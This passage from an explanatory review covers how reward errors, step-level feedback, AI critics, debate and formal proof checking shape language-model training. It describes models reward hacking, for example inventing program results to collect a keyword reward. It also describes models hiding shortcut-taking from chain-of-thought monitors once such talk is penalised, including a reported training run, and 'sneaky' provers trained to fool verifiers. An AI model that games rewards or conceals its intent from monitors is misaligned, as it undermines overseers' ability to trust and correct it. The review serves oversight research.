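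In general, if a check wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, correct answers lead by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what this does to training over time. They study a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem, and find that the share $p$ of wrong answers changes at the rate

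$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of wrong answers falls toward zero if $J$ is positive, rises toward one if $J$ is negative, and stays the same on average if $J$ is zero, which happens when half of all rewards are flipped. When half of the answers are wrong, flipping 40 percent of the rewards slows learning to a fifth of its normal speed but leads to the same end point. Experiments on Python programming showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning at $J=0$. According to the formula, training also cannot begin if every answer is wrong ($p=1$), however accurate the reward.

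The same end point is guaranteed only without a KL penalty. With one, random errors have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $J$, so the policy settles closer to where it started. Stopping training after a fixed number of steps also leaves less time to recover from the errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with both a KL penalty and a fixed budget in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

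Lv and colleagues explain their result differently. They think an answer with a wrong conclusion often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it does some good. To test this, they ignored correctness and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21 percent, then fell with further training because the model kept re-examining its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

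The results of both experiments depended on what the model had already learned. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, tolerated far less noise. Gupta and Joshi also report that completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while models from other families improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent, so those problems were probably in its training data. High MATH-500 scores after noisy training are therefore weak evidence that the noisy reward taught the model mathematics.

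Lv and colleagues' most relevant experiment for RLHF used learned reward models instead of deliberate flips. They trained policies to answer open-ended questions using reward models that were 85, 75 and 65 percent accurate. The policy trained with the 85 percent model beat the one trained with the 75 percent model by a net 4 percent of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65 percent model by about 25 percent. Small differences in accuracy may therefore matter little and larger ones a lot. However, the weakest reward model also gave more similar scores to good and bad answers, which would slow learning on its own.

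### Wrong answers the model already favours

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real mistakes differ from random flips because a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the model gives it. They also found that some of the supposedly wrong answers in a dataset from earlier research were correct. They removed the 16.4 percent of problems whose labels were correct or otherwise unsuitable, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest.

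Those wrong answers had come from the model itself, so it could easily produce them again. Its average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct answers, but its accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower. That was no better than when the researchers rewarded it only for putting its final answer in the required format. Algorithms designed to cope with noisy rewards did not close the gap. One corrects for a known error rate, but it failed even with the true rate because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

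Zhu and Kang then studied mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 examples from a well-known dataset for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals. The errors lowered accuracy substantially but did not make it collapse, even though they affected more than 60 percent of the examples. Each mistake applied to a single question, and a model could not earn extra reward by repeating it elsewhere.

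### Errors that training can find and repeat

A far smaller error rate can do more damage if one habit earns undeserved reward on every problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) deliberately built such errors into a reward. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, and a program can check those answers exactly. With an accurate reward, the models improved from about 20 to about 90 percent correct. Random errors delayed this progress but hardly changed the final result.

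Systematic false negatives were also fairly harmless. In an extreme case, the reward rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. Failing to reward a correct answer slows training, but it does not reinforce wrong answers.

Systematic false positives were much worse, and their effect depended on which habit they rewarded. In one run, any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned full reward. The model began its answers with the word and went on calculating, but once every answer earned the same reward, the reward no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, and the model stopped improving early. In another run, where the word was "python", the model began to write short programs and invent their results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that they could largely predict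 the outcome from how often the habit occurred before training and whether answers that showed it were more or less accurate than average.

The reward's overall error rate did not predict how well training turned out. When the reward accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, the model's accuracy levelled off. When the reward accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, but training ended worse, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

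These results explain most of the disagreement between the studies. Random flips are unrelated to anything the model can control, so across many problems they push the policy in no particular direction. A wrong entry in an answer key pushes the policy in the wrong direction on one problem. A reward that wrongly favors a particular word, tone or style pushes the policy the same way on every problem, and each time an output that exploits this error is rewarded, such outputs become more common in the next round of training. After comparing the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi also conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. The evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

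A tired evaluator's slip on a logical task is close to a random flip of the reward, and an expert's misunderstanding of one problem is like a wrong entry in an answer key. But when evaluators miss more errors in confident answers, or accept bad arguments for conclusions they expect, their mistakes depend on features that a policy can produce in any answer. Reasoning models' tolerance of random flips does not protect them against these mistakes.

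Occasional access to an accurate reward partly offsets the errors in a flawed one. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their flawed reward and an exact one. Using the exact reward on every tenth training step restored most of the progress in the runs that had levelled off. In the run that had collapsed, they needed it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the habit that the flawed reward had encouraged and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

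## Feedback on single steps and help for the evaluator

Mistakes do the most harm in training when the policy can repeat them in any answer. When a task has no exact reward and needs human judgement, developers have to improve the human verdicts. They can ask people to judge each step of a solution as well as its result, or give them help, such as a second model that points out possible flaws.

### Two mistakes and a right answer

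Suppose a model solves the equation $3(x-2)=12$ in three steps:

$$3x+6=12,\qquad 3x=12+6=18,\qquad x=6.$$

The answer is right, but only because the sign errors in the first two steps cancel. Multiplying out the bracket gives $3x-6$, not $3x+6$. The model should then have subtracted 6 from both sides of its own equation, which would have left $3x=6$.

*Outcome feedback*, a verdict on the final result only, rewards this solution in full. The same two errors cancel in every equation of the form $a(x-b)=c$, so a policy could learn both errors, give the right answer to every such equation and still fail on problems that involve only one of them. For example, it would answer 21 instead of 9 when asked for the value of $3(x-2)$ at $x=5$. *Process feedback*, a verdict on each step, marks the first step as wrong.

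*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) names this ability to locate a mistake as an attraction of process feedback. Its main theorem, however, shows that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps as solutions get longer, provided the data cover the relevant situations well. But the theorem defines an outcome as the sum of the true rewards for all the steps. An answer key that gives full marks to the solution above does not report that sum, so the theorem does not apply to it.

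### The first step-labelled datasets

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers discarded about 20 percent of the data because some annotators agreed too rarely with others and some problems were ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

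Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 80 times as many. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and the neutral label covered steps that were misleading or unhelpful but technically valid. The training used labels only up to the first wrong step. The three kinds of feedback treat the flawed solution to the equation differently:

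| Step | Outcome feedback | Uesato and colleagues' rule | Lightman and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x+6=12$ | Correct | Incorrect | Negative |
| $3x=18$ | Correct | Incorrect | No label |
| $x=6$ | Correct | Incorrect | No label |

Evaluators who stop at the first mistake don't have to label the second step. That step is true of the original equation but does not follow from the line before it, so two careful evaluators could label it differently.

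### What the labels bought

Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In each set-up below, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers then took the most common answer or used a reward model's scores to choose one.

| How the model learned | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
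|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Feedback on steps hardly improved final answers. A model trained only on right answers used bad reasoning more often, but a reward model trained on outcomes removed most of it. To the researchers' surprise, this reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset.

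Step labels were also less reliable than they appear from the averages. For the set-up in the last row, two raters checked 200 solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems. At least one rater found flawed reasoning in 13 solutions (6.5 percent), but both found it in only one (0.5 percent).

Lightman and colleagues found a much larger benefit from step feedback. They had reward models choose among many solutions to the same problem. The model trained on step feedback chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 MATH problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. Harder problems, a stronger base model and far more labels than in the earlier study may all have contributed to the larger benefit.

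The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large step-trained reward model as the evaluator. Feedback on steps still worked better than feedback on outcomes, even when the same evaluator judged the outcomes and could reject correct answers reached through bad reasoning.

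The choice of solutions to label also mattered. The team showed people mainly *convincing* wrong solutions, which the current reward model rated highly although their final answers were wrong. In the controlled experiments, this reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6 compared with choosing solutions at random. Christiano and colleagues had less success when they sent people the pairs on which their reward models disagreed, perhaps because a reward model can be uncertain without being wrong. A high rating for a solution with a wrong final answer does show that the reward model is wrong, but finding such cases requires an answer key.

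Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward model, so their result does not show what happens when training favors steps that the model wrongly scores highly. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

### Ten steps at 95 percent

Small error rates add up over the steps of a solution. An evaluator who judges each step correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, judges all ten steps of a solution correctly $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent, of the time. If one objection is enough to reject a solution, this evaluator will reject about 40 percent of sound ten-step solutions. Such mistakes do less harm when the labels train a reward model, which can average out random errors across similar steps.

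Multiplication can also distort a reward model's scores. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities of its steps being correct, to get the probability that they all were. A sound 30-step solution whose steps each get 0.95 scores 0.21. A five-step solution with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.3 scores 0.24, so it ranks higher despite its probable mistake. Scoring each solution by its weakest step would reverse the order, but would ignore how small doubts add up. Neither rule can penalise a solution for leaving out a step.

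### Cheaper labels from sampled endings

Expert labels for hard mathematics are expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common way to avoid them. A model starts from a partial solution and completes it many times. The label for the last step is the share of these completions that reach the right answer:

$$\text{step score}=\frac{\text{completions with the right answer}}{\text{all completions}}.$$

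If 12 of 16 completions succeed, the step scores 0.75. This needs an answer key but no human verdicts on steps.

The method measures how often continuing from a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the flawed solution above, a competent model that continues from $3x+6=12$ will get $x=2$, so the first step rightly scores near zero. From $3x=18$, it will get 6, so the second step scores near one even though it does not follow from the first. If the model that writes the completions tends to make the same two errors as the solution, it will repeat the second error and reach 6 from the first step as well, and both steps will score high. Labels made this way can therefore reward wrong steps that lead to the right answer, which is the flaw in outcome feedback that step labels were meant to remove.

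*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that reward models trained on steps typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. On these harder problems, they also did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

### Grading the answer and grading the reasoning

In the experiments of 2022 and 2023, people judged steps that were both the model's reasoning and its answer. Today's reasoning models usually write out their reasoning at length, in what is often called a *chain of thought*, and then give a separate answer. Process feedback can apply to either, with very different effects.

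The steps of a proof are part of the product that readers rely on. A policy that loses reward for a bad step has to write a better one, or at least a more convincing one. Readers don't rely on a model's private reasoning in this way, but it is useful to developers because it often reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in 2025 that reasoning models often state that they intend to cheat on a task, using phrases like "Let's hack". If training penalises such statements, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving them out while still cheating.

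The solution of the training objective shows how this happens. Suppose a coding model works honestly 50 percent of the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it in its reasoning 40 percent of the time, and takes one silently 10 percent of the time. Honest work earns 0.5 on average because it sometimes fails, and a shortcut earns 1. A penalty of 1 applies whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. With $\beta=0.25$, the best policy is this:

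| | Honest | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After training, no penalty | 12% | 70% | 18% |
| After training, with penalty | 39% | 4% | 57% |

Without the penalty, the policy would have taken shortcuts 88 percent of the time instead of 61 percent. But shortcuts were still more common than before training, and someone who monitored only the reasoning would think they had almost vanished.

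Google observed a similar pattern in a real training run, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes the run. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

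If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there would have been 126 at the end, with silent ones rising from 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. The drop in vocabulary would then have greatly exaggerated the improvement even among openly mentioned shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, these words stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

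Small amounts of this pressure may do little harm. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read that reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely reassuring, and its author estimated that the evidence removed 80 percent of the concern. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would damage monitoring, and it keeps its policy against grading the reasoning.

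Google similarly uses its monitors' findings to repair training tasks that allow shortcuts, but avoids using the monitors' output as a reward, according to the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz thinks monitoring is getting harder anyway, and suggests that indirect pressure may be part of the reason. A policy that learns to write answers that please evaluators may carry some of that habit into its reasoning.

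The case for process feedback has therefore become narrower. Lightman and colleagues saw a safety advantage in process feedback because it rewards a model for reasoning in a way people endorse. When the reasoning and the answer are separate texts, a developer can safely grade the steps of the answer, but those steps may not show how the model reached the answer. This hardly matters for a proof, whose validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, but it matters more for a plan, because the stated reasons may omit the one that decided the choice.

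### Critiques that point to flaws

Judging every step takes many hours, and most steps are fine. A model can direct an evaluator's attention to the few that may not be. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. When a person had written a summary to mislead, critiques raised the share of cases in which evaluators found the intended flaw from 27 to 45 percent. The models could also detect some bad answers whose flaws they did not describe in their critiques.

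McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied critiques of code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had people insert bugs into model-written code and describe them, to create known mistakes for testing. Their critic, a model trained with RLHF, caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

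The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms, so the person mainly helped by rejecting some of the false reports. An evaluator can often do this quickly when a report is specific. For example, an evaluator can check with one test whether a program fails on an empty list, but can't test a vague complaint about the program's structure.

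Some invented numbers show when more false alarms are a fair price. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug:

| | Buggy programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 71% |
| Evaluator with critic | 15 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 48% |

With the critic, more than half of all rejections are mistaken. But the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect programs, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, grows from $1-0.50-0.05=0.45$ to $1-0.25-0.20=0.55$. Training improves if the false alarms fall on correct programs at random. But if the critic always flags the same harmless habit, such as an unusual but correct way of writing a loop, the policy will learn to avoid that habit, as it would adapt to any other systematic error.

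The errors a critic misses are more worrying. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A critic from the same family as the policy may overlook exactly the bugs the policy writes. An evaluator who sees no criticism may then check less carefully than they would have without the critic. Tests with planted bugs cannot fully measure this danger, because people choose the bugs and may not think of mistakes that only models make.

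### Debate

A critic gives its objection once, and the evaluator has to decide whether the objection is sound. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting a second model reply. Two models defend opposite answers to a question and take turns attacking each other's arguments. A person then decides which model won, and both are trained to win. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so the best strategy is to be honest.

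Chess shows why debate might help with long chains of inference. A forced mate in seven can involve far too many lines of play for an evaluator to check. In a debate, one model claims the mate, the other picks the reply that it thinks refutes the claim, and they continue to alternate moves. After 13 moves, the evaluator only has to check whether the final position is checkmate. A similar argument in complexity theory shows that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time could decide any question in the class PSPACE, whereas without the debate it could verify only questions in NP.

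This reasoning assumes that the debaters choose the best moves. If the opponent overlooks the refutation, a false claim wins, and the evaluator has seen no reason to doubt it. Two copies of one model are especially likely to overlook the same reply. Many arguments, such as those about whether a design will be easy to maintain, also do not narrow to a single point that a person can check directly.

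Experiments with people have mostly tested reading rather than logic. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked human judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debating models could read and quote from. Judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they saw only the question and the answers.

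Part of that gain came from learning what the story contained. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of what the opponent adds. Judges reached 84 percent accuracy after a debate between human experts and 74 percent when they heard only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The results for logical tasks are less encouraging. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic problems. Debate again beat listening to a single adviser, but when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Debaters can quote a fact the judge lacks, but a judge who lacks the skill to follow an inference may not be helped by hearing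 two confident accounts of it instead of one. These judges were models, and people might do better or worse.

### Solutions written for a checker

The policy can also make the evaluator's work easier. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first found that training a model only for right answers made its solutions harder to check. People working under a time limit made nearly twice as many errors when checking the heavily trained model's solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

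They then trained three roles together. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted in a "helpful" role, and wrong solutions that the verifier accepted in a "sneaky" role. Each round gave the verifier new misleading solutions to learn from. As training went on, people became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although no person had taken part in the training.

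However, the model trained for legibility solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, and people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions. The procedure thus trains both clear writing and skilled deception, and the developer has to be sure which one is in use. It also relied on an answer key to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Without a key, rewarding whatever a weak checker accepts would resemble the training that made Wen and colleagues' evaluators more confident in wrong answers.

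### Reasons in place of bare choices

A comparison records which output an evaluator preferred but not why. A written comment such as "the induction fails at $n=2$" makes clear that the problem was the induction and not, for example, the length. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how much such comments help when an expert can judge only a small number of outputs. The expert was a strong Claude model that wrote a detailed assessment and gave a score. A weaker model learned to grade in the expert's place, and the policy trained against its grades. The researchers collected fresh assessments as the policy changed.

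In the two tasks, the model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Training directly on the expert's scores improved the results, and the cheaper method's success was the share of that improvement it achieved.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader given a marking guide based on the feedback | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
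| Weak grader trained on the full assessments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Graders trained only on the expert's scores were much less robust than those given written reasons. In the story task, the policy overoptimised against such a grader sooner, and the grader's scores quickly stopped tracking the expert's. The written reasons therefore gave the grader information that the scores did not contain. But for research plans, a marking guide did not improve on the weak grader alone. Choosing the outputs on which the grader was least certain, or most wrong, did not help either.

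The study used Claude in place of a human expert and judged success by Claude's own scores. It therefore shows how efficiently a grader can learn an expert's opinions, but not whether those opinions are right. A person's reasons might also be less useful than Claude's. Claude explained every score at length, while people may be unable to say what made them doubt a proof, or may give a reason that had little to do with their verdict.

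*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) applied written feedback to logical work. A student model tried to solve a mathematics problem, and a teacher model gave it a hint if its answer was wrong. The teacher had the reference solution, so it could be the same model as the student. It gave the answer away in only about 0.3 percent of cases.

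Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds of such hints. After training on these exchanges, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test, and the improvement carried over to programming and puzzles outside the training. The reference solution made the hints reliable, but a developer who needs human judgement usually does not have one.

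Models that respond better to feedback may also be easier to mislead. According to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind gave agents plausible but wrong suggestions on command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 percent, and a warning to watch for bad advice restored only part of the loss. The agents received this advice during use, not training, but an evaluator who explains a mistaken verdict well could do similar damage in training.

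### When help becomes a suggestion

An evaluator who sees a machine's verdict first may start from it and adjust too little, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this by giving crowdworkers subjective labelling tasks with and without suggestions from a language model. According to a column in the Hindustan Times, the suggestions did not make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their choices closer to the model's. When the researchers used the resulting labels to test the same model, its measured performance rose.

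These tasks had no single right answer, so the study could not measure whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate. On a proof or a program, following a good suggestion is sensible, but it also makes evaluators' errors alike. Suppose people are right 70 percent of the time on their own, with independent errors, and a machine is right 80 percent of the time. An evaluator who always copies the machine improves to 80 percent. But a majority of five independent evaluators would be right 84 percent of the time, while a majority of five who copy the machine would still be right only 80 percent of the time. The five who copy would also agree on every item, which a developer could easily mistake for proof of quality.

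Developers can limit anchoring by recording the evaluator's verdict before showing any help and again afterwards. If some items have known answers, developers can count how often the help turned a wrong verdict into a right one and how often it turned a right verdict into a wrong one. They can also mix in a few deliberately false critiques to measure how readily evaluators accept them. A critique anchors evaluators less if it has to name something they can test, such as an input on which the program fails, and does not give an overall verdict. These measures take time, and in commercial labelling people often approve answers a model has already drafted instead of first reaching their own verdict.

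## Replacing human verdicts with automatic checks

With step labels, critics and debates, a person still gives the final verdict. For some tasks, a program can give it instead by comparing an answer with a key, running tests or checking a formal proof. The program applies the same standard to every output, regardless of how many it has checked or how confidently the output is worded. But people write the keys, the tests and the statements to be proved, so their mistakes can still affect what the policy learns.

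### Learning from answers that pass

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with such checks. The company started with a language model trained on general text and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program compared each final answer with the key or, for programming problems, ran the code on tests. Answers earned one reward for passing this check and another, equally weighted, for following the required format.

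The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

It raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and every answer has the right format, the values are these:

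| Answers that pass | $A$ for a passing answer | $A$ for a failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 of 16 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training reinforces a passing answer most strongly when few of the 16 answers to a question pass. If all pass or all fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

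DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, so the program checked about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent three minutes on each would need about 133 working years. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, above the average human competitor's score.

The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Guo and colleagues had avoided using human solutions partly because people often leave out such checking. Comparisons may also discourage checking, as Zhao and colleagues argue, but a reward for correct answers does not penalise the extra length.

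### Where DeepSeek kept learned rewards

Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models to score final answers or single steps in reasoning tasks, because they had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training. Their settings would have made exploitation easy. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and they replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the model near its starting point.

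They still used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which can't be checked against an answer key. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also scored the reasoning. These rewards applied only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the policy could learn to exploit them with longer training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

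The final stage also continued the rule-based training. It changed scores on open-ended requests much more than scores on reasoning:

| Test | Before the final stage | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6% | 65.9% |

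Language models judge the answers in the first two tests. The helpfulness model was trained on a language model's verdicts in ArenaHard's format, so part of the gain may reflect how such judges score answers rather than how useful people find them.

Human preferences also conflicted slightly with correctness. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

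### A proof that needs no evaluator

The case for replacing human verdicts is strongest in formal proof. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, the *determinant* is $ad-bc$ and the *permanent* is $ad+bc$. The formulas for larger grids have far more terms, but there are shortcuts for calculating the determinant. The conjecture implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

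As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least

$$e^{\,c(\ln n)^{4/3}}$$

operations for an $n$-by-$n$ grid, where $c$ is some positive constant. Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $e^{k\ln n}$, and $c(\ln n)^{4/3}$ eventually exceeds $k\ln n$ for every $k$. The number of operations therefore grows faster than any polynomial. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

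Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It rejects a proof with a missing step, which an evaluator can overlook in a written proof. The kernel itself could have bugs, so programmers have written separate versions of it. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers.

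Such a check also works on proofs that nobody could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also from November 2026, which is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and announced full confidence in the proof a day after the result became public. The checker's verdict, like the result of a self-play chess game, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the individual steps.

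### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks a proof of the formal statement it receives, but someone has to compare that statement with the claim in the accompanying paper. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that Lean's check does not establish that the two mean the same thing.

Some mistakes in a formal statement are noticeable because they make it impossible to prove. The theorem about the permanent excludes number systems in which $1+1=0$, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant. Without this exclusion, the statement would be false and Lean would accept no proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the formal definition of a calculation accidentally forbade using an intermediate result twice, the theorem would cover only a weaker kind of calculation and would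 not settle Valiant's conjecture, but Lean would still accept a proof of it.

A policy in training can earn rewards from such slips. Suppose a developer asks a prover to prove or disprove that if $a-b=0$, then $a=b$, and writes the statement for Lean's natural numbers. Their subtraction stops at zero, so $3-5$ is 0, and the prover can disprove the statement with $a=3$ and $b=5$. The disproof is valid and earns the full reward, but it doesn't apply to ordinary subtraction.

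How much a person must read depends on the theorem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A mathematician can check that line in a minute. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements, but a mistake in one can't make the final theorem false, because the kernel checks the whole proof. Checking the statement of Valiant's conjecture takes more care, since its meaning depends on definitions of circuits, their size and the permanent.

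In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that the community had no clear guidance on how to use Lean to verify a contentious or important theorem, especially when an AI or a crank had written the proof. Reading the statement and its definitions still takes far less work than reading 17 million lines. Lean also cannot check whether a theorem was worth proving or whether its proof explains anything.

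### Wrong programs that pass

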